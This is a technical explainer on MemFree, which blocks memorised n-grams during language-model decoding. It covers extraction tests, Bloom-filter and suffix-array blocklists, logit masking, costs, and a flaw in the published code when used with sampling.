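# Blocking Memorised N-grams During Text Generation: How It Works, What It Leaves Behind, and How It Compares with Rewriting

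## Why models repeat training text and where it can be stopped

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a vast collection of documents, adjusting its billions of internal numbers (called weights or parameters) until it predicts the next word well. Most of what it learns is general, but some is specific. Given the right opening, a model may reproduce a software licence, a song lyric or a page of a novel word for word from its training data. Researchers call it memorisation when the weights store such a passage, and extraction when the model outputs it.

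One defence acts while the model is generating text. It keeps a list of short word sequences from the protected text, and whenever the next word would complete one of them, it makes the model pick a different word. The best-known version is MemFree decoding, from 2022. The defence's strengths and gaps follow from how a model produces text.

### How a model writes

A model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The sentence "The ferry leaves the north pier at noon." has nine tokens if each word is one token and the full stop is another. Names and rare words often take several tokens each.

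The model generates text one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. After "The ferry leaves the north pier at", it might give "noon" a probability of 0.6 and "dawn" 0.2, and spread the remaining 0.2 over all other tokens. Decoding is the procedure that uses these probabilities to choose the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it chooses "noon" every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks "dawn" about one time in five. Top-k sampling, a common variant, keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. With k = 2, "noon" rises to 0.75 and "dawn" to 0.25. After the chosen token is added to the text, the model computes new probabilities for the next position.

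An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and a text of L tokens contains L − n + 1 of them. The example has seven 3-grams, starting with "The ferry leaves", "ferry leaves the" and "leaves the north". Because the 3-grams overlap, the word "north" appears in three of them. Replacing it with another word removes all three, though a reader would see almost the same sentence.

### Testing for a memorised passage

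To test whether a model has memorised a passage, researchers give it the first part (the prefix) and compare what it writes next with the true continuation. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) describe the standard test in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. The prefix and continuation are 50 tokens each, the model uses greedy decoding, and only an exact match counts as success. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) uses 25 tokens for each and reports that OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, completes many training documents word for word, especially licences.

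Greedy decoding gives a yes or a no. Under sampling the same prompt can lead to different answers, so newer work computes how likely the exact continuation is:

P(continuation | prefix) = P(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × P(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × P(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

Multiplying fifty probabilities gives a small number even when each one is high. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.9 would write all fifty only about once in two hundred attempts. In the book study, Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if its probability is at least one in a thousand, which requires a geometric mean of about 0.87 per token. Ordinary prose that a model has not memorised almost never reaches that threshold.

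Short continuations are much weaker evidence of memorisation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, ran the test on Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B and on comparable passages from outside it. With ten-token continuations, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages, but it also completed the unseen ones about a quarter as often because their wording was predictable.

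If a test fails to extract a passage, the model may still have memorised it, because a different prefix might bring it out. Recall also depends on where the prefix starts. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports far better recall from the beginning of a repeated excerpt than from windows spread across it.

### Repetition and size

Each time a passage appears in training, the adjustment makes its wording slightly more probable, so repetition is a likely cause of memorisation. The cleanest evidence comes from *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), an experiment that inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data up to 256 times, randomly assigning the number of copies of each text. Memorisation rose with the number of copies, and a model with 8 billion parameters showed it at fewer copies than one with 1 billion. The same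 number of copies produced less memorisation in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. When the copies appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model showed no memorisation of them.

*FictionalQA* (2025) describes the effect of repetition on memorisation as the most widely corroborated result in the field, and the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that the effect grows faster than the number of copies. According to *Position* (2026), apparent cases of memorisation after a single exposure are often templated text or frequent patterns that the model can rebuild. The copies need not be identical. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes models that piece a passage together from several similar versions, which makes repetition harder to spot in the data.

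Larger models tend to repeat more of their training text. For *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained four models on the same 33.6 billion tokens. The smallest completed 76,648 passages exactly, and the largest, with 2.8 billion parameters, completed 175,813. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) found the same trend across twenty open models. Within the OLMo 2 family, the count rose from 39,219 at 1 billion parameters to 96,284 at 32 billion. Larger models also memorise text that occurs less often. But the rate differed up to a hundredfold between families, depending heavily on their training data, so size alone is a poor guide to how much a particular model will repeat.

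Models do not memorise most of their training text. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so completely that the researchers recovered nearly the entire book by prompting the model with the book's first few words.

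### Exact copies and near copies

A verbatim copy matches the protected text exactly, while a near-verbatim copy has small changes but is still recognisable. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), who introduced MemFree in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, report up to twice as many memorised passages when they count close matches as well as exact ones. One of their examples is a pop lyric in which "I got" had become "I've got".

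More recently, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of near copies from the effect of sampling in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. They tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. They counted a fifty-token continuation as a near copy if it was within five edits of the original, where each edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token.

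| Share of passages extracted | Exact copies only | Near copies included |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Top-k sampling, probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The sampling figures are lower bounds because the search can miss some continuations. The rates stayed close to zero on passages from after the model's training cutoff, so lucky guesses do not explain the gap.

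An older Llama model with 13 billion parameters continued one passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly with probability 0.14. Its greedy answer was a near copy, which the exact test scored as a failure. When the researchers included the near copies their search had found, the probability of getting the passage in some recognisable form was at least 0.72. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, they found 1,289 passages of the novel that top-k sampling could never reproduce exactly but could reproduce as near copies. A check for exact fifty-token matches would miss all of these near copies, which often differed from the original only by a space beside a dash.

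### Why it matters

Concerns about privacy and copyright drive the work on defences. Training data from the web contain names, addresses and other personal details. In the *Hubble* experiment, an attacker who already had most of a person's biography could recover the missing details from the 8-billion-parameter model with nearly perfect accuracy once the biography had appeared 16 times in the training data. Copyright is a concern because a model that prints a protected passage produces a copy, and, as Cooper and colleagues explain in the book study, the law may also treat the model itself as a copy of what it has memorised. Courts are still working through both issues. A defence that acts on the output can help only with the printed copy, since the passage stays in the weights.

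### Four places to intervene

The earliest place to stop repetition is the training data. Developers can delete duplicates, and *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* cites a tenfold drop in memorised output after one such clean-up. Developers can also leave out protected text, but an existing model must then be retrained. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, call this prohibitively expensive for the largest models and add that the new model may be worse, because copyrighted text tends to be of high quality. A model can also complete passages that were removed from its training data. When Liu and colleagues deleted every passage their model had completed and retrained it from scratch, the new model still completed about 40% of them. Some remained in the data as near-duplicates, and others followed a pattern, such as counting, that the model could continue. Much stricter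 filtering, which also removed partial matches, reduced the figure to about 1%.

Developers can also change the training itself. Differentially private training limits how much any single example can influence the weights, which gives a mathematical guarantee against memorising it. It also produces weaker models, which is why no leading language model used it when Ippolito and colleagues wrote in 2022. A milder measure, based on the *Hubble* results, is to place sensitive text early in training so that the model can forget it as it trains on later material.

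The remaining options leave the model's weights unchanged. At each decoding step, software can alter the model's probabilities before the next token is chosen. MemFree does this by ruling out particular tokens. Anchored Decoding, by He and colleagues, runs a second model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, and keeps the main model's probabilities within a set distance of the second model's.

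Finally, software can check the finished answer for copied passages. The crudest method discards any answer that contains one and runs the model again until it produces an answer without any. If the model assigns a high enough probability to the memorised text, every attempt fails and the user gets nothing. Post-hoc rewriting has a model reword the copied parts instead of discarding the whole answer.

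### Measuring how close a copy is

Comparing these defences requires measuring how close the generated text is to the training text. Three measures recur in the research, and a slightly altered sentence shows how they differ: "The ferry leaves the old pier at noon."

BLEU measures how much the output overlaps with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the geometric mean of four numbers, the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-token sequences that also occur in the original, and is reduced if the output is shorter than the original.

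*Example:* the shares are 8/9, 6/8, 4/7 and 2/6, which gives a BLEU score of about 0.60.

Ippolito and colleagues count a passage as memorised if it scores above 0.75. The altered sentence scores below that, even though only one word has changed, because one word affects a large share of the n-grams in such a short text. The same change in the middle of a fifty-token passage would leave a score of about 0.95.

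Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Researchers count it in tokens or characters, and often divide it by the length of the longer text so that long and short passages are comparable.

For example, changing "north" to "old" takes one token edit or four character edits. Dividing the four character edits by the original's 40 characters gives 0.10.

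The longest common subsequence is the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. ROUGE-L, a common score in these studies, is based on it.

*Example:* the two sentences share eight tokens in order, everything except the changed word.

LCS can also stand for the longest common substring, which allows no gaps, and He and colleagues use it that way. By that measure the overlap is only four tokens, "The ferry leaves the". A defence that changes a word here and there can therefore look very effective on the longest common substring and much less effective on the longest common subsequence.

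How much copying a defence stops thus depends partly on the measure used, and it is only one of three questions to ask. The second is whether ordinary answers stay fluent and accurate, and how much longer they take. The third is what the defence guarantees, as opposed to what it achieved in a test. The exact wording of the guarantee matters. MemFree can ensure that no listed n-gram will be completed, but the paper that introduced it reports that recognisable passages still got through.

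## Building the list of forbidden n-grams

MemFree's guarantee covers only the n-grams on its list, so its protection depends on how that list is built. Before generation starts, whoever runs the model must choose which text to protect, how long the n-grams should be, what unit to count them in and how to store the list. The right length depends on how much text is protected. A list drawn from a few novels can use short n-grams without interfering much with ordinary writing, but a list drawn from a whole training set needs longer ones.

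### Which text to list

The widest list contains every n-gram in the training data. It covers anything the model could have memorised word for word, including personal details that nobody thought to protect, but also proverbs, software licences and the names of laws. Only someone with access to the training data can build this list. Ippolito and colleagues therefore tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, a family of open models whose training data, an 800 GB collection called the Pile, is public.

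A shorter list can hold only the text that the model is likely to have memorised. One could find that text directly by running every n-gram through the model and keeping the ones it predicts well, but this would mean processing the whole training set again. Ippolito and colleagues instead used repetition as a proxy for memorisation and listed the 10-grams that occur at least ten times in the Pile. They then prompted the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo with passages from its training data. Blocking the listed 10-grams reduced the number of passages it completed exactly from more than 12,000 to four, all of which occur fewer than ten times in the Pile.

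The threshold leaves out rarely repeated text, yet the remainder is small, probably because the threshold applies to n-grams rather than whole passages. A passage that appears three times may contain a stock phrase that appears thousands of times. Blocking that phrase is enough to prevent an exact match, though a reader might still recognise the rest of the passage.

Operators who worry mainly about copyright can list only the works they want to protect. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, fill their filter with only a copyrighted corpus. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024) uses one filter for news articles and another for books. Operators can build such a list without the training data and without knowing whether the model has seen the works on it. But the list can protect only the works it contains,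 a limit that Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, notes of blocklists in general.

He and colleagues made the list smaller still. When they tested MemFree, their software fetched the best-matching passage for each prompt from a large store of books or Wikipedia articles, and the list held only n-grams from that passage. They tried values of n from 3 to 10. In five of six model pairs, no value of n closed three quarters of the gap in copying between the unprotected model and one trained only on openly licensed text. Poor retrieval may partly explain this, because no choice of n helps when the list lacks the passage the model is copying.

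An operator can also exempt sources whose text it is content to see repeated. Ippolito and colleagues suggest Wikipedia and legal documents as examples. This allows the model to use wording that is hard to avoid. Their list of forbidden n-grams included "Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974" and "As of the census of 2000, there were 133", a stock phrase from Wikipedia's articles on American towns.

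Skipping a source, however, does not keep all of its n-grams off the list. If a listed news report quotes a skipped statute, the quoted n-grams are still blocked. To unblock them, the builder must subtract the exempt source's n-grams from the finished list. But if Wikipedia is exempt, this also unblocks any protected lyrics it quotes.

### How long the n-grams should be

A small n forbids common phrases, but raising it lets longer copied runs through. How small n can be depends on how often short sequences recur by chance. When *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) searches a large corpus for text from songs and books, it ignores matches of fewer than five words because they are often coincidental. Marone and Van Durme (2023), in *Data Portraits*, measured chance matches in a large sample of the Pile, counting characters instead of words.

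| Length of sequence | Share that recur elsewhere in the sample |
|---|---|
| 10 characters | 79% |
| 25 characters | 7.5% |
| 50 characters | 1.6% |

Some matches of 50 characters, or about eight words, don't indicate copying. For example, one 50-character match that Marone and Van Durme found between the Pile and newspaper articles published three years later was little more than the name "National Counterintelligence and Security Center".

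A larger corpus produces more of these coincidences. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, indexed 360 billion tokens of the Pile and compared the index with separate documents written by people. For each token in those documents, they found the longest run of tokens just before it that also occurs in the index. The median run was six tokens long and the mean was about eight. So at half of all positions, the writer had just completed a 6-gram that a list built from the whole corpus would forbid. A list built from a few books contains far fewer sequences for ordinary prose to match, so it can use a lower n.

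The upper limit on n depends on how long a copied run must be for a reader to recognise it, because a run shorter than n tokens never triggers the block. With n = 10, the model could copy all of the nine-token sentence "The ferry leaves the north pier at noon." because it contains no 10-gram.

Ippolito and colleagues chose n = 10 by inspecting examples, since they saw no clear objective to optimise. They call the choice cautious because it forbids "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog." and even the single word "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious", which takes at least ten tokens. They suggest a larger n for factual tasks, where the name of a single person or institution can fill ten tokens.

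### Tokens, characters and small differences

MemFree's list contains sequences of tokens. This is convenient during decoding because the model already works in tokens, but it ties the list to one tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Liu and colleagues had to build a second index of the Pile when they switched from Llama 2 to GPT-Neo, which uses a different tokeniser.

The same n can also cover very different amounts of text. GPT-Neo's vocabulary is based on English, so words in other languages often break into several tokens. One of the 10-grams on the MemFree list is the German "zum neuen Vorsitzenden" ("as the new chairman"), which is only three words.

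Counting characters avoids both problems. Zhang and colleagues use sequences of 25 characters. During decoding, however, software must turn each candidate token back into text before checking it.

An exact comparison misses a match if a single space differs. Normalisation reduces such misses by converting both texts to a common form first. Marone and Van Durme normalise spacing so that code matches at any level of indentation. Zhang and colleagues normalise spacing, punctuation and capitals.

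For example, converting text to lower case, removing punctuation and leaving single spaces between words makes "The Ferry leaves - the north pier" identical to "the ferry leaves the north pier".

A normalised list would catch many of the near copies of *The Great Gatsby* described earlier, in which only a space had changed. The operator must normalise the list and the model's output in the same way, or even exact copies may fail to match. Normalisation also increases the number of innocent phrases that match.

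Word-for-word matching can miss copied text when some of the words have been changed. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds exact matches between a model's answer and its training data. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested that tool on code with renamed variables. It did well on stretches of seven tokens, which rarely contain a variable. On stretches longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source highly was 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method's, because each new name split the copied code into short pieces that many files share.

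Fingerprinting handles such changes better. It computes short codes from many pieces of each text and counts how many codes the two texts share, so the matching pieces need not be next to each other. But this only measures how similar the texts are and doesn't identify which token a decoder should forbid next.

### How a Bloom filter works

A Bloom filter represents the list without storing the text itself. It has a row of bits, all 0 at first, and several hash functions. A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text.

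To store an n-gram, software passes it to each hash function and sets the bits at the resulting positions to 1. To look up an n-gram, it computes the positions the same way and reads the bits. If any bit is 0, the n-gram is not on the list; otherwise, the filter reports it as listed.

The following toy filter has 12 bits, numbered 0 to 11, and two hash functions. The positions are invented for the example.

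| Step | 3-gram | Positions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store | the north pier | 2 and 7 | Both bits become 1 |
| Store | north pier at | 4 and 7 | Bit 4 becomes 1; bit 7 already is |
| Store | pier at noon | 1 and 10 | Both bits become 1 |
| Look up | pier at noon | 1 and 10 | Both are 1: listed |
| Look up | pier at dawn | 4 and 9 | Bit 9 is 0: not listed |
| Look up | a cold morning | 2 and 10 | Both are 1: listed, wrongly |

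The last row is a false positive. "A cold morning" is not on the list, but two other 3-grams set both of its bits. Five of the 12 bits are 1, so an unlisted 3-gram has about a (5/12)², or 17%, chance of being reported as listed.

False negatives cannot occur, and MemFree's guarantee depends on this. Storing an n-gram sets all of its bits to 1, and later additions never change a 1 back to 0. A lookup checks those same bits, so it always finds them all set for a stored n-gram.

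The false-positive rate depends on how full the filter is. After software has stored N n-grams in m bits with k hash functions, a given bit is still 0 with a probability of about e^(−kN/m). A false positive requires k bits that are all 1:

p ≈ (1 − e^(−kN/m))^k

For a given amount of memory, this rate is lowest when about half the bits are 1. Each additional hash function then halves the rate, so p = (1/2)^k. Solving for the number of bits and hash functions gives:

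m = N · ln(1/p) / (ln 2)²

k = (m/N) · ln 2

A false-positive rate of 1% requires about 9.6 bits per n-gram and seven hash functions (rounded up), the number Ippolito and colleagues used. A rate of 0.1% requires about 14.4 bits and ten functions. Each further tenfold reduction adds about 4.8 bits per n-gram. The formula does not depend on the length of the n-grams, so a 100-gram takes no more space than a 3-gram.

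The formula also gives the number of entries a published filter can hold. Ippolito and colleagues report that their filter of repeated 10-grams is 1.6 GB, enough for about 1.3 billion 10-grams at 9.6 bits each. They give 40.5 GB for a filter of all the Pile's 10-grams, repeated or not, which implies about 34 billion.

Lookups are fast. One processor core performed 10,000 of them in about 50 milliseconds, or five microseconds each.

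### Storing every position or only some

MemFree as published takes n-grams from every position in the text, so they overlap. Marone and Van Durme save space by storing only non-overlapping blocks of n characters. When they check a new text, they look up the n-character sequence starting at each position, because they cannot know where the original blocks began.

The saving weakens the guarantee. Suppose that n = 3 and that the list stores the ferry sentence in blocks of three tokens:

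The ferry leaves | the north pier | at noon .

The four-token copy "ferry leaves the north" contains no complete block, so the filter misses it. Adding the neighbouring token on either side would complete one. In general, the filter can miss a run of up to 2n − 2 units, made up of the last n − 1 units of one block and the first n − 1 units of the next. Any longer run contains a whole block. When every position is stored, the filter can miss only runs of at most n − 1 units.

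For blocks of 50 characters, that means 98 characters compared with 49. The difference hardly matters when searching for copied documents, since a long copied passage contains many blocks. It matters more for a blocklist, which is meant to keep copied runs short.

Marone and Van Durme built their filter, which they call a Data Portrait, to let people check whether a text was in a model's training data. With blocks of 50 characters and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the filter for the Pile is 27 GB, about 3% of the size of the text. They put the size at 18 GB for a rate of 1% and 36 GB for 0.01%, in line with the formula. In a test on newspaper text written after the Pile, the measured false-positive rate was 0.07%. Storing a block starting at every character would take roughly fifty times as much space, more than the Pile itself.

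This comparison casts doubt on the 40.5 GB figure for MemFree. The Pile contains at least 360 billion tokens, and therefore nearly as many 10-gram positions. For only 34 billion of the 10-grams to be distinct, about nine in ten positions would have to repeat a 10-gram from elsewhere, but Marone and Van Durme found few repeats among sequences of similar length. A filter for 360 billion entries at a 1% false-positive rate would need more than 400 GB. Storing only every tenth position would bring the filter close to 40.5 GB, but Ippolito and colleagues describe adding every n-gram. Listing a whole training set is therefore likely to need a filter much larger than 40.5 GB.

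Storing separate blocks also makes the protected document harder to reconstruct if other people can query the filter. If the filter stored every n-gram, an attacker who knew one could rebuild the document by guessing the next token, checking it and repeating. Separate blocks force the attacker to guess n tokens at once.

### Exact indexes

An exact index gives no false matches because it stores the text itself. It is usually a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted by the text that begins there.

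For example, the endings of "banana" in alphabetical order are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". They begin at positions 5, 3, 1, 0, 4 and 2, counting from 0, and those six numbers are the suffix array. The two endings that begin with "an" are next to each other, so a search that repeatedly halves the list finds both quickly.

The infini-gram index of Liu and colleagues applies this idea to trillions of tokens. It uses seven bytes per token, two for the token itself and five for its entry in the suffix array. For an n-gram of any length, the index returns the number of occurrences and the documents they come from, so an operator could change n or the frequency threshold without rebuilding it.

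Other designs trade size against speed. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier exact indexes took up two to 29 times as much space as the text. Its own index takes up 0.44 times as much, because it compresses the text and keeps only a sample of the suffix array, recomputing the rest when needed. It indexes raw bytes, so it does not depend on a tokeniser.

The table compares four ways of recording the Pile. The size for infini-gram follows from seven bytes per token.

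| Structure | Size | Time per lookup | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemFree's filter, 10-grams seen ten or more times | 1.6 GB | 5 microseconds | 1% |
| Data Portrait, every 50th character position | 27 GB | About 0.1 milliseconds for a short text | 0.1% |
| Infini-gram mini | 588 GB | Up to 0.4 seconds for a short string | None |
| Infini-gram | About 2,500 GB | About 13 milliseconds | None |

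Lookup time matters most when software must check every token before the model can continue. Infini-gram can return all the tokens that follow a given four-token sequence in the Pile in 31 milliseconds. A decoder could use this query to find every forbidden token at once, but doing so would add about six seconds to a 200-token answer. Exact indexes are better suited to checking finished text. *OLMoTrace* reports checking an answer of about 450 tokens against trillions of training tokens in 4.5 seconds on average.

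### Adding and removing works

Software can easily add a work to a Bloom filter by storing its n-grams, without changing the existing entries. Zhang and colleagues list this as an advantage of their method. But the designer sizes the filter for a certain number of entries, and the false-positive rate rises as it fills. By the formula above, a filter built for a 1% false-positive rate reaches about 16% when it holds twice the planned number of entries, so the operator must leave room for growth or rebuild it.

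Removing entries is harder. An operator may need to do so when a publisher grants a licence, a copyright expires or somebody has listed a common phrase by mistake. Changing an entry's bits back to 0 would also break other entries that share those bits. In the toy filter, deleting "north pier at" would clear bits 4 and 7. The filter would then miss "the north pier", which also needs bit 7, so it would no longer be guaranteed to have no false negatives.

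The simplest remedy is to rebuild the filter from the remaining works. A counting Bloom filter replaces each bit with a small counter. Adding an entry raises its counters and removing it lowers them, but the filter typically needs about four times the memory. A cuckoo filter stores a short code for each entry and can delete that code later. With either design, the builder must record a shared n-gram once for each work that contains it. Otherwise, removing one work would unblock n-grams that the others still contain. An exact index is more flexible. Liu and colleagues can remove a set of documents from theirs by indexing the set separately and subtracting its counts from those of the full index.

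An operator could also keep a separate Bloom filter for each publisher and delete it when that publisher grants a licence. However, each added filter raises the overall chance of a false positive. With 100 filters, each with a 1% false-positive rate, an unlisted n-gram would have a 63% chance of matching at least one. Reducing the combined rate to 1% would require a rate of about 0.01% in each filter, which takes twice as many bits per entry as a single filter with a 1% rate.

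## Forbidding a token as the text is written

Once the list exists, MemFree runs alongside the model and repeats the same steps for every token:

1. The model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary.
2. Software takes the last n − 1 tokens of the text so far, including the prompt.
3. It adds each candidate token to them in turn and looks up the resulting n-gram in the blocklist.
4. It sets the probability of every candidate that would complete a listed n-gram to zero, and rescales the others to add up to one.
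5. The usual decoding method chooses from the tokens that remain.

In practice, the software makes this change just before the probabilities exist. A model first computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. A logit of minus infinity becomes a probability of exactly zero, and softmax does the rescaling. If z(v) is the logit of token v, the new logit is:

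z′(v) = −∞ if the last n − 1 tokens followed by v form a listed n-gram

z′(v) = z(v) otherwise

### A worked example

Suppose n = 3 and the list contains every 3-gram from two protected sentences, "The ferry leaves the north pier at noon." and "Meet me on the pier at midnight." A user types "The ferry leaves the north pier at" and asks the model to continue. The last two tokens are "pier at". This example limits the model to four possible next tokens, with invented probabilities.

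| Candidate | Probability | 3-gram it would complete | On the list? | Probability after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noon | 0.60 | pier at noon | Yes | 0 |
| dawn | 0.20 | pier at dawn | No | 0.80 |
| midnight | 0.15 | pier at midnight | Yes | 0 |
| dusk | 0.05 | pier at dusk | No | 0.20 |

Greedy decoding now chooses "dawn". At the next step the last two tokens are "at dawn", and since "at dawn ." is not on the list, the model can end the sentence there.

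The prompt contains several listed 3-grams, such as "the north pier". MemFree does not change them because it controls only the tokens that the model adds.

### Why one n-gram per candidate is enough

A text of 100 tokens contains 91 10-grams, but Ippolito and colleagues look up only the one that ends in the candidate token, because adding a token creates only one new 10-gram. The other 90 were already in the text, so the software has already checked each of them unless it lies entirely within the prompt.

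Longer copies need no separate check. The first 10 tokens of a 50-token copy form a 10-gram, and if that 10-gram is on the list, blocking it stops the copy there.

Some of the n-grams that the software checks begin in the prompt and end in the answer. In the 2022 experiments, the filter often found a match at the first generated token, because the prompts were excerpts from the training data and the natural next token frequently completed a listed 10-gram.

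### Sampling, and a flaw in the printed code

The block is meant to work with any method of choosing a token, but the order of operations matters. With top-k sampling, Ippolito and colleagues remove the forbidden tokens first and then keep the k most probable of the rest. In the example, with k = 2, this leaves "dawn" and "dusk". If the software kept the top two tokens first, it would have "noon" and "dawn", and removing "noon" would leave only "dawn". If both were forbidden, no token would be left.

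The procedure that Ippolito and colleagues describe tests every token in the vocabulary, but the Python code in their appendix checks tokens from most to least probable and stops at the first allowed one. The code subtracts 1,000 from the logit of each forbidden token it finds before stopping, which makes that token's probability practically zero. It does not suppress forbidden tokens ranked lower.

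This does no harm under greedy decoding, which takes the first allowed token anyway, but sampling can still pick a forbidden token. In the example, the code removes "noon", finds that "dawn" is allowed and stops, so "midnight" is still available. After rescaling, "dawn" has a probability of 0.5, "midnight" 0.375 and "dusk" 0.125, so the model would complete the listed 3-gram "pier at midnight" more than a third of the time.

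The published results stand because all the experiments used greedy decoding, but anyone who reuses the code with sampling loses the guarantee. The risk is greatest for stock phrases with many variants. For example, the list probably includes variants of "As of the census of 2000, there were 133" from articles about other American towns, with other numbers after the same nine tokens. The code would block only the numbers that rank above the first allowed token.

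Testing every token in the vocabulary would fix this, but it would be slow. The Llama 3 models have about 128,000 tokens, so at five microseconds per lookup, one processor core would need about 0.6 seconds for each token of the answer. Drawing a token first and then looking it up is much faster. If the token is forbidden, the software removes it and draws again. The allowed tokens keep their relative probabilities, so the result is the same as if the software had removed every forbidden token in advance. For top-k sampling, the software can go down the ranking until it finds k allowed tokens.

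*Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* describes a similar shortcut, in which the software checks the chosen token and, if it fails, moves down the ranking until one passes. The guarantee still holds under sampling, because the software checks every token before the model writes it. However, the shortcut can distort the probabilities, since a rejected token's whole share goes to the next allowed token in the ranking.

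### Discarding the whole answer instead

Ippolito and colleagues compare MemFree with the cruder method of discarding a copied answer and running the model again, which they call retroactive censoring.

If the model gives each correct token of a memorised passage a probability of 0.999, it reproduces 50 tokens exactly in about 95% of attempts, and the software needs about 20 attempts on average to get a different output. With greedy decoding, every attempt is identical, so the user never gets an answer.

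Retroactive censoring can also be too lenient. In the version that Ippolito and colleagues describe, the software looks for the complete output in the training data, so it would pass a mostly copied answer that departs from the original after 40 tokens. An operator could avoid this by searching the finished answer for listed n-grams, but might then need very many attempts to get a clean one. If an answer had ten places where the model gave a forbidden token a probability of 0.9, only one attempt in ten billion would avoid all ten. MemFree would choose another token at each place.

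Starting again has the advantage of producing fewer altered copies of protected text than MemFree. As an invented example, suppose that a model begins its answer with a protected lyric 90% of the time and with a sentence of its own 10% of the time. Once it has begun the lyric, it gives the forbidden next token a probability of 0.99. With retroactive censoring and the same list of n-grams, about 11% of attempts succeed: 10% are the model's own sentence and 0.9% are the lyric with a changed word. About one accepted answer in 12 follows the lyric. With MemFree, nine in ten do, because the block acts only after the model has begun the lyric. However, MemFree needs only one attempt, while retroactive censoring needs about nine.

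### The 2022 experiment

Ippolito and colleagues published the method in October 2022 and tested it on four GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The test passages came from an earlier study of memorisation, which had drawn 30,000 strings of 150 tokens from the Pile. Ippolito and colleagues gave each model the first 50 tokens of a string and had it generate 50 more.

The largest model's exact completions fell from more than 12,000 to four. The first number is not a rate for ordinary text, because the earlier study sorted its strings into 30 groups of 1,000 by how often they occur in the Pile. Heavily repeated text therefore makes up far more of the sample than of the training data.

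The fall from 12,000 to four is also less impressive than it looks. Each of the 50 generated tokens ends one 10-gram, and blocking any one of these 10-grams prevents an exact match. A complete list would therefore guarantee zero exact matches. The experiment measured only how much the frequency threshold let through, not whether readers would still recognise the passages.

### Running cost

Lookups are so fast that MemFree adds very little computing time. Ippolito and colleagues report a mean of 42.1 lookups per 50-token answer and a maximum of 1,111. The mean cannot include every lookup, since each of the 50 tokens needs at least one. The chart's caption describes 1,111 as the largest number of matches, so the mean probably also counts only the candidates that the filter rejected.

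On that reading, an average answer needs about 92 lookups, which take less than half a millisecond. The worst case needs about 1,160, or six milliseconds. The rejections are unevenly spread, with more than 50 in about one answer in eight.

Results on newer models are similar. In tests by He and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B produced its first token after 186.3 milliseconds with MemFree and 181.3 without it. The speed after that was the same to within rounding. Their own method, Anchored Decoding, was about 1.1 times slower than the unprotected model because it uses a second model. The memory needed for MemFree's filter is a bigger drawback than the delay.

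### Access and later versions

MemFree needs access to the logits at every step, before the model selects a token. The company that runs a model has this access, and so does anyone who runs an open model on their own machines. A customer who receives just the finished text can only check it afterwards.

Software for running models now commonly lets operators insert such a block. NVIDIA's *Logits Processing*, a guide to its Dynamo software, describes an interface that lets an operator's own code change the logits at each decoding step. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, applies the same principle to lists of banned words. At each step, it compares the end of the text with every banned sequence. If the text ends with all but the last token of a sequence, vLLM gives that last token the lowest possible score. This blocks all forbidden tokens at once, so it is safe with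 sampling. But the computation grows with the length of the list, so this method can't be used for a list of a billion n-grams.

An alternative is to store the list as a dictionary in which each sequence of n − 1 tokens points to the tokens that may not follow it. One lookup then returns every forbidden token. The dictionary takes more memory, because it has to store the sequences in some form, while a Bloom filter needs only a few bits for each.

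*To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) uses the same mechanism to keep reasoning models from repeating themselves in a loop, which can happen after developers make a model smaller by removing some of its weights. Here the list holds the n-grams already in the model's context, and the software sets a token's logit to minus infinity if that token would complete one of them again. The researchers tried n = 8 and n = 32 and chose 32.

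*Don't Say It!* (2026), a study of models playing the word game Taboo, shows why it helps to consider the preceding tokens. At every step, one of its methods bans every token that could begin a forbidden word, which sometimes also blocks harmless words that share its root. MemFree bans a token only after a particular sequence of n − 1 tokens, so "noon" is forbidden after "pier at" but allowed everywhere else.

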